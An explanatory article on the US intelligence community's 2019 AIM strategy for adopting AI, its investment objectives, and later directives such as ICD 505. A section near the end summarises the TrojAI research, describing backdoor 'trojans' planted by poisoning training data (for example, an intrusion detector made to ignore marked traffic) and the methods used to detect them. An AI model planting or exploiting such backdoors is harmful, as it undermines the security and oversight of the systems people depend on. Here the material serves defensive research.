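# The AIM Initiative: the US intelligence community's 2019 strategy for augmenting intelligence using machines

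## The problem the strategy set out to solve

The United States intelligence community (IC) is the set of federal agencies and offices that collect and analyse intelligence. In 2019 it had 17 members: 16 agencies, including the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the others. ODNI was created after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Cipher Brief's *The Great Expectations for Susan M. Gordon* describes its job as making the agencies share information better. On 16 January 2019, according to C4ISRNET's *How the intel community could use machines and AI*, ODNI released *The AIM Initiative*, a 17-page unclassified strategy for bringing artificial intelligence (AI) into the work of the whole community. AIM stands for "augmenting intelligence using machines".

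Dan Coats, then Director of National Intelligence, and his principal deputy, Sue Gordon, each signed a foreword. An "AIM Implementation Team" wrote the text. Its members came from ODNI, the CIA, the NSA, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), the Pentagon's intelligence office, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery and makes maps, and the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs the spy satellites. The team wanted the eventual implementation plan to be the IC's own rather than ODNI's plan for it, but ten of the IC's 17 members had no named representative on the team.

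The published file's internal name ends in 092518, which suggests that the text was settled in late September 2018, almost four months before its release. According to the overview, the strategy gives guidance on "creating a classified activity to generate strategic advantage", but the table of contents has no section for it, so the public text is probably only part of what the agencies planned.

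### AIM before the strategy

Much of the thinking came from NGA. In June 2017 its director, Robert Cardillo, created the post of director of artificial intelligence, automation and augmentation, three terms that ODNI later shortened to "AAA technologies". Gordon was his deputy until that summer. In a joint interview with Coats in February 2018 (Trajectory's *Full Court Press*), she credited NGA with teaching her how urgently the agencies needed machines to handle data, "because we're just being overwhelmed by it". Coats said the community lacked the human capacity to analyse everything it collected, but warned against overselling AI as a replacement for people whose judgment rests on years of experience.

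The idea became official policy on 9 July 2018. ODNI's *IC2025 Vision and Foundational Priorities* (2018), a memo from the two leaders to the workforce, put "Augmenting Intelligence Using Machines" first among six priorities and tied all six to the budget guidance for fiscal years 2020 to 2024. At a defence intelligence conference in Omaha that August, Gordon announced a planned AIM centre and said she liked the name because she cared more about outcomes than technology. The name was not quite settled, since C4ISRNET's report from Omaha gave it as "Automated Intelligence using Machines".

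AIM was still loosely defined in September 2018, when La'Naia Jones, the IC's deputy chief information officer, described it to reporters as an idea and "a way of doing business", and as neither a technology nor a programme office, according to Nextgov's *3 Ways Intelligence Agencies Are Using AI* (2018). Officials were auditing the routine tasks that analysts and collectors did by hand, to free them for intelligence work itself. The 2019 strategy therefore put in writing an effort that already had a name and a place in the budget guidance.

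### The argument

Coats wrote in his foreword that the pace at which data were generated and collected was increasing exponentially, but the workforce available to interpret them was not growing at that rate. The AIM Initiative says the volume of data had long exceeded the intelligence community's ability to understand it, or even to find the most relevant parts. Recruitment could not close this gap, because a staff that grows by a few per cent a year falls further behind every year.

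The gap was dangerous because of rivals such as Russia and China, which ODNI said were investing aggressively in AI for military and intelligence purposes. ODNI also warned of AI techniques that could blind or deceive the IC. Gordon's foreword adds that sensing, communications and computing power were spreading around the world and eroding advantages that only the United States had once held. The public text gives no figures for Russian or Chinese spending on AI.

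The AIM Initiative concluded from these premises that machines should take over well-defined processes and support human experts in the rest. Large recent advances in AI for computer vision, language processing and game playing gave some reason to think this was possible. Private firms had also invested $26 billion to $39 billion in AI in 2016, according to a McKinsey estimate the strategy cites, and the agencies could adopt much of the resulting work without paying to invent it.

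The appendix defines *automation* as computational systems that perform repetitive tasks. *Augmentation* means using information technology to strengthen human intelligence in some task, with the human at the centre. The appendix contrasts this with autonomous systems, which carry out tasks without human intervention. It defines *narrow AI* as a system built for a single purpose that cannot be generalised to others, and states that all existing applications were of this kind. It later uses the term in a stricter sense, for tools that solve one problem with one kind of data, such as face recognition or translation. The second sense matters more to intelligence work because an analyst may have to combine different kinds of data, such as an intercepted call and a satellite photograph.

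Jones gave an example of the intended division of work between machines and analysts. A computer can report that an airfield is empty, she said, "but it can't tell us why".

Complaints about overload are much older than AI. The Space Review cites a 1965 report in which the CIA's Inspector General found that the number of photo-interpreters had grown by about 3 per cent a year for five years while the volume of imagery doubled annually. Over five years, that meant 16 per cent more people for 32 times the imagery. The profession survived, presumably by leaving much of the imagery unexamined. A widening gap between data and analysts therefore doesn't by itself show that intelligence is failing. That depends on what the unread material contains, and the unclassified strategy gives no examples of warnings missed because there were too few analysts.

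Gordon herself warned in an April 2018 keynote to a geospatial intelligence conference that AI for single kinds of data could make matters worse in the short run, because it would give more information to analysts who still had limited means of making sense of it (Trajectory, *Building to Scale and “Creating Anew”*, 2018). Cardillo described a similar problem at the same conference (*GEOINT 2018 Symposium*, 2018). He said NGA had generated more than 50 million indexed observations from imagery in a year, three quarters of them by algorithm, but most of the data remained hard to access and so hard to use. Automating the first reading of an image shifts the bottleneck to the people who must judge the result. The strategy seems to reflect this concern, since its long-term research goal is sense-making, the creation of understanding in highly complex situations.

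### The two figures behind the argument

The drafters supported the claim of exponential growth with two numbers. The first is a forecast that global web traffic would rise from 1.2 zettabytes a year in 2016 to 3.3 zettabytes in 2021 (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes). That is a factor of 2.75 over five years, and the yearly rate follows from the fifth root:

(3.3 ÷ 1.2)^(1/5) − 1 = 2.75^0.2 − 1 ≈ 0.22

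Growth of 22 per cent a year is exponential in the mathematical sense, doubling the total in nearly three and a half years. The source, *The Zettabyte Era* (2017) by the network equipment maker Cisco, gives 24 per cent because it uses less heavily rounded monthly totals of 96 and 278 exabytes.

The figure is a weak measure of the IC's burden. Cisco was forecasting all traffic that uses the internet protocol, including traffic on business networks, which is broader than "web traffic". It also expected video's share to rise from 73 to 82 per cent, which means video would account for nearly nine tenths of the growth. Traffic is measured in bits moved, so a film that a million households stream is counted a million times, though it holds no more information than one copy. Some of the growth was relevant to intelligence. Cisco expected traffic from internet-connected surveillance cameras to increase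 sevenfold over the period, much faster than the total, but to still make up only 3.4 per cent of internet video by the end.

Nancy Morgan, the IC's chief data officer, gave a better indicator at an industry forum. According to HSToday, she said the IC had collected and produced more data in the past two years than in all the years before. Taken literally, this means the IC's total data had at least doubled in two years. That is growth of at least 41 per cent a year, well above Cisco's rate for the world's networks. She gave no volumes, and there are no public figures to check her claim against.

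The strategy also cites an estimate by NGA's director, Cardillo, that at the current, accelerating pace of collection, the agency would need over 8 million imagery analysts by 2037 to process all imagery data. The estimate comes from *Small Satellites Big Data*, a speech he gave at a small-satellite conference in Utah in August 2017. He said the agency would need eight million analysts if it tried to "manually exploit" the imagery due to reach it over the following two decades, which he called "clearly not a viable solution".

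The estimate is the number of people NGA would need to read the imagery it expected to receive if analysts kept working as they did in 2017. NGA was not forecasting that it would hire that many. The following April, Cardillo told his audience that even in the best of budget times the agency would be about 7.999 million people short.

Sources differ on what the eight million covers. The prepared text of Cardillo's June 2017 speech, which appears in Breaking Defense's *Cardillo*, limits the estimate to commercial satellite imagery, but Trajectory's *NGA Eyes Analytic Assistance* quotes the same speech as covering all the imagery NGA would collect. Federal News Network reported that he gave the figure as six million on another occasion, at Georgetown University. It is also unclear whether Cardillo meant the staff NGA would need in the twentieth year, as ODNI understood him, or the labour needed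 to read twenty years of images. Where he gives the number, he states neither a rate of collection nor a reading speed, so outsiders cannot reproduce the calculation.

The estimate of eight million analysts is also hard to reconcile with another claim in the same speeches, that NGA might receive a million times more geospatial data within five years. If analysts kept reading by hand at the same speed, a million times the data would require a million times the analysts, so eight million would be enough only if eight people could have read everything that arrived in 2017. "Geospatial data" covers more than imagery, which may explain some of the mismatch, but the two numbers are very unlikely to have come from the same calculation.

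The estimate of eight million analysts assumes, among other things, that an analyst's speed stays fixed. Yet Cardillo himself described a tool that traced a river delta's coastline in under six minutes, a task that would have taken an analyst five hours. If every task sped up by that factor of 50, which is far too generous, the work would still require 160,000 analysts, while NGA's entire workforce was about 14,000.

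A second assumption, that somebody must look at every image, never matched how NGA worked. Cardillo told the Georgetown audience that in the film era, a picture no one examined went into the library. Much of what analysts did examine was routine. Lopez's *Artificial Intelligence Can Free Imagery Analysts to Focus More on the Unknown*, citing NGA's director of analysis, Susan Kalweit, estimates that analysts may spend up to half their time on familiar activity in places that everybody is already watching. The strategy's own goal is also narrower than total coverage. In Gordon's words, "If it is knowable, and it is important, then we know it."

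After these adjustments, the number is useless for planning, but the trend it describes still holds. One supplier, Planet Labs, was taking 1.5 million pictures a day according to Federal News Network, which is more than 100 for every NGA employee, including those who never look at imagery. NGA's leaders also still held the same expectation about staffing. Frank Whitworth, then the agency's director, told Defense One (2024) that he did not expect the number of eyes or brains to increase and would need AI to provide an advantage.

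### Why one plan for the whole community

The AIM Initiative gives three reasons why 17 organisations needed a single strategy, even though several of them had already begun their own AI work.

People with AI skills were scarce, and private firms competed hard for them. The agencies also competed with one another, which ODNI wanted to stop. It proposed new incentives and hiring models, and wider use of the joint duty programme, which lends staff from one agency to another.

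The next reason was that agencies were duplicating work on data. Most machine learning at the time needed large sets of examples labelled by hand, and when one agency kept its labelled data to itself, others had to repeat the work. The strategy therefore declares training data, and the models that agencies build from them, to be assets of the whole IC. Where secrecy prevents an agency from sharing the data, it should still share the resulting model and the lessons learned. The strategy accepts need-to-know rules but says that agencies must not use them as an excuse to limit sharing unnecessarily. This reason was the most likely to meet resistance, because sharing would mean giving up some control over material that agencies exist partly to protect.

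The last reason was infrastructure. AI needs computing power, storage and common standards, and the IC had been building a shared system, the IC Information Technology Enterprise, since about 2011. Gordon said in the *Full Court Press* interview that the system had cut the time needed to give an officer access to another agency's data from as much as a week to hours. Separate AI programmes on separate networks would have undone that gain.

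The AIM Initiative acknowledged one of the limits to the case for a common plan. It expected improvements within single collection disciplines, such as signals intelligence or imagery, to drive most of the change in the near term, and individual agencies could largely make those improvements alone.

The strategy forecasts that agencies will rely more on machines, and its four investment objectives run from immediate needs to long-term research. It sets no numerical target for that reliance, such as a share of tasks to automate or a number of analysts' hours to free, although Cardillo had announced in 2017 that NGA aimed to automate 75 per cent of its video analysts' tasks. The strategy's objectives also have no calendar dates. An undated one-page summary on the website of AFCEA, an association for communications and intelligence professionals, gives "the next decade" as the horizon for the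 vision but does not date any of the steps.

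## The four investment objectives and the order of adoption they assumed

Private firms were spending far more on AI than the government, and the IC was spending only a fraction of what the Pentagon did. ODNI therefore based its investment plan on agencies buying what industry had already built and keeping their own research funds for problems that industry had little reason to work on. It divided the work into four objectives, labelled "immediate and ongoing", "short term", "medium term" and "long term".

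The plan assumes a rough order of adoption, though its time labels are not a strict sequence. Agencies would sort out their data, buy tools for single kinds of data, develop tools that combine several kinds, and eventually get machines that help people understand what the combined data means. AI assurance, the work of testing, monitoring and securing AI systems to limit the damage when they fail, is a medium-term objective, but research on it is also among the immediate tasks.

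### Data and computing

The immediate task was to put the agencies' data and computers in order, because ODNI believed AI depended on that foundation and could not replace it. Agencies were to open their data to many different analytic tools, maintain training data for every collection discipline, agree on labelling standards, and keep enough current hardware available. They were also to revise their rules so that software could do more to assemble and vet training data.

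The same objective includes scientific and technical intelligence on how foreign governments use AI, and a closer study of the commercial supply chain. ODNI promised little new capability from this stage alone. The benefit would come later, when a tool one agency had bought could run on another agency's data.

This work was likely to be slow. Dean Souleles, the strategy's primary author according to BigMarker's *Outgoing Chief Technology Advisor*, gave one reason in Defense One's *Spies Like AI* (2020). He said image recognition worked so well because academics had published ImageNet, a collection of 14 million labelled pictures of everyday things. The IC needed similar labels for its classified collections but could not hire anonymous online workers to add them. Cleared staff would have to do the labelling, presumably including some of the analysts whose time ODNI wanted to save.

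### Commercial tools and the AIM Center

In the short term, agencies were to quickly adopt the best commercial and open-source AI, beginning with "shovel-ready" projects that could start at once. The executive summary limits this objective to narrow AI, but the main text covers all AAA technologies, including simple process automation. ODNI also wanted agencies to adopt usable work from the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the IC; its Pentagon counterpart, DARPA; the national laboratories; and In-Q-Tel, a venture investor that serves the intelligence agencies.

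The main new institution was to be an AIM Center, where AI specialists from across the IC would build prototypes with industry experts. Nancy Morgan said in 2019 that the community was establishing a center in Washington called the "AIM Innovation Hub", according to MeriTalk. Souleles and Thomas Drayer, who had led cloud computing work at the NSA (Potomac Officers Club, *Thomas Drayer*), each directed it for a time. Their biographies don't give staff numbers or name any prototype that reached analysts.

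The one-page summary on AFCEA's website lists a wider set of jobs for an "IC AIM Network", including removing legal and policy obstacles and learning more about rivals' AI. It is unclear whether the network and the hub were the same thing.

### Multimodal AI: joining an intercepted call to a video

Multimodal AI, one half of the medium-term objective, relates different kinds of information, such as text, audio and images. Developing it depended on policy as much as research. A model cannot learn how intercepted speech relates to imagery if no one is allowed to hold both in one dataset, so ODNI wanted new rules to break down the "stovepipes" between collection disciplines.

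The appendix lists five technical problems that match, in places almost word for word, the five in the survey *Multimodal Machine Learning* (Baltrušaitis, Ahuja and Morency, 2017), which the strategy does not cite. To illustrate these problems, suppose the NSA intercepts a call in which a man says the trucks have left, and a drone films his compound the same afternoon.

*Representation* is the problem of turning both recordings into numbers that one model can use. Baltrušaitis and colleagues distinguish two approaches. A joint representation computes a single code from all the inputs,

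x_m = f(x_1, …, x_n)

while a coordinated one computes a separate code for each input and trains the two to be similar when the inputs match,

f(x_1) ~ g(x_2)

The choice matters for intelligence work because neural networks that use joint representations do not naturally handle missing inputs, and on most days the agency will have only a video or only a call.

*Translation* means converting one kind of data into another, such as describing the video in words so that an analyst can search it. "Three trucks leave by the north gate" and "a convoy departs" can both be correct, so the machine's output can't be scored against a single right answer.

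*Alignment* means finding the seconds of video that the caller is talking about. "The trucks have left" could mean they left a moment ago or that morning, and the clocks on the two recordings may be out of sync.

*Fusion* combines the sources into one judgment. Suppose the analyst starts with even odds that the trucks carry fuel. The video shows shapes that are three times as likely if they do, and the caller uses a phrase that is four times as likely if they do. If the two clues are independent, the odds become 3 × 4 = 12 to 1, a probability of 92 per cent. If the caller was only guessing from the same shapes in the yard, his phrase adds nothing and the odds stay at 3 to 1, or 75 per cent. A system that cannot distinguish these cases will be overconfident. Baltrušaitis and colleagues report such overlap in speech recognition, where video of the speaker's lips helped mainly when the sound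 was noisy, because both sources carried much the same information.

*Co-learning* uses one kind of data to improve a model of another. Engines may be audible behind the caller's voice, and the agency may have thousands of labelled truck videos but hardly any labelled engine recordings. The video can then supply labels for the sound. After training on enough pairs of video and sound, a model might identify the truck from its sound when cloud hides the compound.

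### AI assurance

The other half of the medium-term objective is based on how machine learning fails. A model's performance depends on its training data, and ODNI gave the example that an image classifier trained on ground-level photographs may fail on overhead images. DARPA's *Learning with Less Labeling* describes the same weakness when a vision system gets a new sensor or viewpoint, and adds that adapting an old model can take nearly as much labelled data as training a new one. An agency that bought a commercial classifier in 2019 might therefore still have had most of the labelling to do.

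A model that fits its task can also get worse over time because of "concept drift", changes in the world that make what it has learned out of date. In ODNI's example, software that sorts malware into types becomes less accurate as programmers write new malware. Concept drift also occurs with military targets when a rival repaints its vehicles or changes its routines. ODNI wanted agencies to monitor their models continuously and, where possible, correct them automatically, using methods from control engineering.

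AI systems are also vulnerable to deliberate attack. ODNI cited research in which changing a single pixel made an image classifier give the wrong answer, and it judged that fooling an AI system takes considerably less effort than building one. Jason Matheny, a former director of IARPA, told Defense One that the makers of famous game-playing and face-recognition systems had not built them to withstand adversaries who spend billions on defeating them.

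Most of ODNI's remedies were ordinary engineering practices. Agencies should define metrics before a project starts, test on a schedule, monitor performance in use and involve people repeatedly. Systems should also be able to show users and overseers the reasons for their outputs. For critical decisions, including those about classification, dissemination or human life, ODNI also asked for "some degree of proof of correctness". Read strictly, this requirement would probably have kept machine learning out of such decisions, since ODNI conceded in the same text that very little theory existed to predict when machine learning would fail.

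The call for human involvement also conflicts with the reason for adopting AI. The machine saves little time if an analyst checks every output, and some errors get through if she checks only a sample. ODNI did not state how much checking was enough and left binding rules to later policy.

Its timing has a similar weakness. The guiding principles require assurance work to proceed alongside AI systems, but under the investment plan, agencies would buy commercial tools in the short term and fill the assurance gap in the medium term.

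### Sense-making

ODNI described its long-term objective, sense-making, least concretely. In a hypothetical case, a good fusion system could report that three fuel trucks left a compound at ten past two. Sense-making would mean working out what the departure meant, for example whether a unit was moving, resupplying or staging a deception.

That would require basic research on how to represent knowledge, goals and intent, how to identify people and things from incomplete data of several kinds, and how to generate connected discourse. ODNI wanted officers and machines to work from a shared model of a situation, which it thought would give them a basis for trust. It said existing and planned public and private investment would not be enough.

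Progress here would be hard to measure even with a clear plan, because an analyst can check whether a machine counted the trucks correctly but may never learn why they were moving.

### People, contracts and money

All four objectives depended on non-technical conditions. ODNI's rule that models and training data belong to the whole community also covered the rule sets and knowledge bases that record what experienced officers know. Without that rule, the AIM Center would have had little to build on beyond what each agency chose to share.

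The workforce plan aimed to recruit people before industry salaries drew them away. Agencies would pay for students' education in return for service, hire some experts before their security clearances came through, and create roles that needed no clearance. They would also publish unclassified problems that resembled their own, so that outsiders could work on them. ODNI wanted every officer to understand how AI would fit into their work, but did not expect them all to learn to code. The strategy was followed by a talent exchange with industry, in which visiting experts would serve tours of 6 to 12 months. According to ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Information Sheet 2022* (2022), published three years after the strategy, the first stage sent IC officers to companies while officials were still finalising procedures for bringing in industry's experts.

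New software must be certified before it can run on a secure network, and ODNI asked agencies to prioritize certification so that outside products could arrive sooner. ODNI also wanted more flexible contracts, such as agreements that trade government data for algorithms, purchases of analysis as a service, and public prize competitions.

The public text gives no budgets or dates for the four objectives. ODNI also set no measures of success for them, although it complained in the same document that too many AI projects began without metrics to show whether the investment was on track. The acronym list includes an "Intelligence Community AAA Implementation Plan", which may contain the missing figures.

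In 2021, a task force at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, recommended in *Maintaining the Intelligence Edge* that Congress help create a flexible, multi-year technology fund for the Director of National Intelligence. This suggests that AIM had not brought the director enough flexible, multi-year funding.

### How the investment rule held up

ODNI said the private sector had "few incentives to invest" in two areas: low-shot learning, and adversarial AI together with assurance. The strategy defines low-shot learning as recognising objects after seeing only one or a few example images. This is useful to an intelligence agency, which may have only one photograph of a new missile. The government was already funding related work. In July 2018 DARPA (2018) launched a programme to cut the data needed to build a model by a factor of a million, and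 to adapt one with hundreds of labelled examples instead of millions.

Industry got there quickly, first with text. Sixteen months after the strategy came out, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presented OpenAI's GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). A user could put worked examples in the prompt, typically 10 to 100, and the model would attempt the next case without retraining. On a set of trivia questions, it scored 64.3 per cent with no examples, 68.0 with one and 71.2 with several. The last score was a record among models that had to answer without looking anything up, including those trained on the task. GPT-3 still did poorly on some tests of reading and inference.

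*Flamingo* (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022) described a DeepMind model that learned from text, pictures and video on the web. With 32 examples per task, it beat the best specially trained systems on 6 of 16 image and video benchmarks, using about a thousandth of their task-specific data. On a standard test of questions about pictures, it scored well below the best specially trained system, at 67.6 against 80.2.

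ODNI had misjudged the commercial incentive. Brown and colleagues explained that needing a large labelled dataset for every new task limited the usefulness of language models, so companies were losing customers to the same problem that troubled the agencies. GPT-3 could also write news articles that readers struggled to tell from human ones. This was early progress on the "discourse generation" that ODNI had placed in its long-term research.

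Multimodal AI has also gone from a gap for the government to fill to a product it can buy. In *FlowBench* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra judged spatial relations in real images more accurately than people in every category. On questions about whether objects lay within a given distance, it scored 85.6 per cent and people scored 71.3. The comparison is rough because people and models answered different subsets of the questions. People still beat all the base models on simulated scenes.

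Commercial models also do well on satellite images. The best performer in *EarthRecord* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, answered 193 of 226 questions (85 per cent) correctly in all three runs. It got 13 right in only some runs and 20 wrong in every run. An analyst could spot the 13 by running the model repeatedly, but probably not the 20.

Overhead imagery still needs specialist work. *Foundation Models in Remote Sensing* (2026) describes how models built for it have moved from single sensors to combining optical, radar, spectral and laser data. Learning from a few examples remains an open research topic in this field, and *Locally Consistent Transductive Information Maximization for Few-Shot Remote Sensing Scene Classification* (2026) notes that a model's accuracy with no examples does not reliably predict how well it adapts when given a few. None of these works tests intercepted signals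 or classified sensors, where the commercial lead may be much smaller.

IARPA's newer projects fit this division of labour. In April 2026 IARPA released five AI programmes for material such as geospatial imagery and open-source video (IARPA 2026). Aaron Lukas, ODNI's principal deputy director, said they would bridge the gap "between emerging solutions and successful application". That aim is closer to adapting existing technology than to the basic research ODNI planned in 2019.

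ODNI's concern about reliability has held up better. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, arranged in groups of four close variants. The five best models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8 per cent when they had to be right over repeated tries and across the variants. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less there than on text. One question involves counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them, a task fairly similar to counting the aircraft on a runway.

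Small error rates matter at the scale that worried ODNI. Planet Labs was taking 1.5 million pictures a day, and a model that misread 3 per cent of them would make 45,000 mistakes. The true rate could be much lower, because Kelly and colleagues built their test from questions that at least one model had already failed. Their team works at Google, so industry clearly has some incentive to study reliability. But answering easy questions consistently differs from resisting an enemy who is trying to cause errors.

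The IC did spend its own money on that second problem. IARPA announced its TrojAI programme in February 2019, a month after the strategy's release, and began it in 2020. The programme looked for "trojans", hidden changes that make a model misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger. For instance, an attacker could poison an intrusion detector's training data so that the detector ignores any traffic carrying a certain mark.

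Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, describe two main ways to find trojans. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters. It is fast but works best on small models. Trigger inversion searches backwards for an input that sets off the bad behaviour. It takes far more computing but worked better as models grew. Detectors built for one type of AI often failed on another. They also raised false alarms over "natural" trojans, which are flaws that a clean model learns by itself, such as treating grass as a sign of a cow.

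No method could guarantee the complete removal of a trojan. Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved security challenge and list models with more than seven billion parameters among the areas the programme did not cover. In 2020, the year TrojAI began, GPT-3 was already 25 times that size.

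## How later law and policy took up the strategy

The 2019 strategy named executive sponsors but set no binding rules. ODNI believed that AI adoption in private firms was linked to strong executive leadership, so it had its principal deputy director, then Sue Gordon, sponsor the strategy with the Deputy Executive Committee, a group of the agencies' deputy heads. Policies on acquisition, classification and analytic integrity would come later, after consultation with lawyers and with civil liberties and privacy staff. ODNI also promised a dedicated policy and legal effort to remove barriers to data sharing. The governance plan did not assign anyone to check how agencies used AI.

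### The inspector general's warning

The Inspector General of the Intelligence Community audits and investigates programmes under the Director of National Intelligence. In the office's *Semiannual Report* (2019), signed on 30 April, Inspector General Michael Atkinson noted that none of AIM's four investment objectives explicitly covered oversight. He wrote that an "investment asymmetry" between using AI and overseeing it "could lead to an accountability deficit". Inspectors might lack the people and tools to judge whether an AI system was secure, its analysis sound and its use legal.

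AI assurance, which ODNI did plan to fund, addresses only part of this concern. A face-recognition system that is accurate and hard to fool can still run searches that the law forbids. An engineer testing the system would probably miss those searches, but an inspector might find them in the search logs.

Atkinson could not show how large the asymmetry was. He cited public reports of hundreds of millions of dollars in planned AI investment across the national security agencies, but gave no figure for oversight.

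Most of the response Atkinson described came from the inspectors. ODNI's AIM lead had briefed a forum of the IC's inspectors general in early March. Atkinson's office planned to collect data on how agencies were using AI, train inspectors in AI, and evaluate what the IC was investing in oversight. It was still pursuing that work in November, according to Federal Times' *Here's how a national intelligence watchdog is improving AI oversight* (2019). These steps could improve the inspectors' skills, but they didn't oblige ODNI to change AIM's investment plan.

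### From ethics principles to legal duties

In July 2020 ODNI published AI ethics principles for the IC, along with a framework of questions to help staff apply them. The documents gave all the agencies a common vocabulary for matters such as lawfulness, transparency and human judgment. But they were guidance, and agencies still set their own limits on AI use. Nearly four years later, The Washington Times (2024) reported that ODNI wanted a directive to give the agencies a common understanding of those limits.

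Congress gave the principles some legal force in December 2022, through section 6702 of the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2023. According to ETO AGORA's *FY2023 NDAA, Section 6702*, the Director of National Intelligence must establish policies for acquiring, developing and using AI that are consistent with the 2020 documents or their successors. This duty falls on the Director, so an analyst who ignored one of the principles would not break this law by doing so.

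The Act also requires the director to give agencies guidance on budgeting for AI, and requires each agency head to name a senior official to lead AI work. Its stated purpose, to "accelerate and increase" the adoption of AI, is much the same as AIM's, but section 6702 does not mention AIM.

The original text set no deadline. In December 2023, Congress gave the director until 22 December 2024 and specified what the policies had to contain. The current law, as it appears in PolicyRisk's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies*, requires the director to review the policies every year and to set minimum guidelines on when to retrain or retire a model, how to enforce performance targets in contracts, and when to test a model's resistance to attack. Some of these duties match weaknesses that ODNI had identified in 2019, such as concept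 drift and the lack of metrics.

### The AIM group and the chief AI officers

AIM continued as an office within ODNI. Its director, Rachel Grunspan, told a conference that the agencies had been discussing an "AI-first IC", in which everyone from leaders down would look for ways to use AI in all parts of their work (MeriTalk). Michaela Mesquite, who had helped lead development of the ethics framework, was AIM's acting chief while ODNI drafted its AI directive.

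Mesquite said in DefenseScoop's *IC preparing its own tailor-made artificial intelligence policy* that ODNI's policy team wrote the rules in a "black box" and that the AIM group supplied "the expertise and ideas to inform them". She said the directive had to come first because standards and other guidance would depend on it. Her account is the clearest public evidence that the 2019 initiative contributed to the binding rules that followed.

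A council of chief AI officers, with officials from all 18 members of the IC, also worked on the directive. It was led by John Beieler, whom ODNI named the community's first chief AI officer in spring 2024. According to Federal News Network, when Beieler confirmed the appointment, the council had been meeting every two weeks for two months and was reporting directly to Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence. ExecutiveGov (2024) reported that the council was also updating ODNI's AI strategy.

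The new post had causes other than AIM. MeriTalk (2024) noted that Beieler's appointment came a week after the White House budget office told federal agencies to name chief AI officers within 60 days. The 2022 Act had already required the agencies' AI leads to meet regularly with the director, which is roughly what the council did.

In August, Beieler told The Washington Times (2024) that the drafting group had grown out of a gathering of machine-learning staff more than five years earlier. The timing fits AIM's early days, but the article does not connect the gathering to AIM. Beieler also said the rules should hold up regardless of who ran the government the following year.

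### How ICD 505 works

Haines signed the directive, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), on 17 January 2025, 26 days after Congress's deadline and three days before the change of president. Numbered Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 505, it binds every IC agency. It cites as its legal authority section 6702, the National Security Act and Executive Order 12333, the main presidential order on intelligence activities.

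ICD 505 also advances the goals of National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which the Biden White House issued in October 2024. The memorandum fulfilled a requirement of Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, according to Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). ICD 505 does not mention AIM, so the evidence that AIM influenced it comes from Mesquite's account of the drafting.

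Suppose NGA wants to buy a model that counts vehicles in satellite images. The directive does not apply while NGA tests the model before buying it. If NGA goes ahead, it must approve the model for this particular use, and its chief AI officer must oversee the model until NGA retires it.

NGA must also enter the model in a registry that the rest of the IC can search, with exceptions for especially sensitive entries. An analyst at DIA could find the vehicle counter there and ask to use it, which might save DIA from buying its own. DIA would have to approve it separately for the new use.

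*Risk and waivers.* The IC's chief AI officer sets a common framework for managing risk, which must include at least the restrictions on use and the basic safeguards from NSM-25 and its companion framework. NGA can waive a basic safeguard on its own authority, but it must normally report the waiver within three days to the IC's chief AI officer, who then makes it available to ODNI's civil liberties officer. Neither officer has to approve the waiver first, so the rule does more to inform ODNI of exceptions than to prevent them.

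Once the model is in use, NGA must keep testing it for unexpected changes in performance, continuously or at intervals that NGA chooses. It must also audit the model periodically. ICD 505 doesn't set a frequency for these audits or require an outside auditor, so it doesn't address much of Atkinson's 2019 concern. It does require procedures for reporting misuse, including anonymously when appropriate, and the civil liberties officer must report to the director each year on AI oversight.

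ICD 505 requires an agency that shares data produced or "substantially influenced" by AI to tell the recipients, for example with a watermark. NGA would have to do this if it sent AI-generated vehicle counts to DIA. The directive does not define "substantially influenced". Agencies can omit the notice for operational or security reasons, or to protect sources and methods, and those exceptions could cover a lot of intelligence work.

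The DIA analyst must be able to challenge or reject the count, and she remains responsible for any conclusion she draws from it. She can see from a label that she may need to check the number, but the label doesn't give her time to recount the vehicles in a thousand images. The 2019 strategy therefore left a question that is still unresolved: how much checking is enough.

In 2019, ODNI suggested sharing models when their training data had to stay secret, but ICD 505 limits this. An agency's chief AI officer must decide whether a model could reasonably reveal or recreate classified data used to train it. If it could, its outputs normally take the highest classification and the tightest handling restrictions of all that data, and the model must run on a network approved for such material. A single top-secret source could therefore prevent colleagues with only secret-level access from using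 the model. The rule is sensible because a model that can repeat its training data is partly a copy of it, but it makes models harder to share than the strategy implied.

ICD 505 left much of the detail to later guidance, including the contents of registry entries, the rules for data about Americans, and the method for judging whether a model could leak secrets. As a result, agencies had a binding directive in January 2025 but not everything they needed to carry it out.

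### Changes under the new administration

ODNI later made a technical amendment to ICD 505 to reflect President Trump's orders against diversity programmes. ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence*, the version of the directive that Haines signed, included the IC's diversity chief among the officials who advised on discrimination law and bias. The amendment removed the diversity chief from that group but kept the ban on unlawful discriminatory bias and the references to NSM-25.

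In December 2025 Congress went further, writing the title of chief AI officer into section 6702 and requiring testing standards for AI models in proportion to their risk. The IC's chief information officer has until 18 December 2026 to identify commonly used AI systems that other agencies could reuse with little modification. The agencies must then adopt policies to promote sharing the systems' code and models, where practical and consistent with protecting sources and methods. This sharing requirement, now law, is close to AIM's principle that models belong to the whole community, but the provisions do not cite the 2019 strategy.

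*DNI Gabbard Announces Largest-Ever Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Investment and Modernization Effort*, which ODNI published in March 2026, lists the office's technology work over the previous year. Most of the items are completed steps, such as a shared repository of security authorisations that spares agencies from assessing the same software twice. In the last item, ODNI says it "is developing the policy framework, governance, and standards" to accelerate AI adoption for cybersecurity and other critical technology. ODNI does not explain in the release how this framework would relate to ICD 505.

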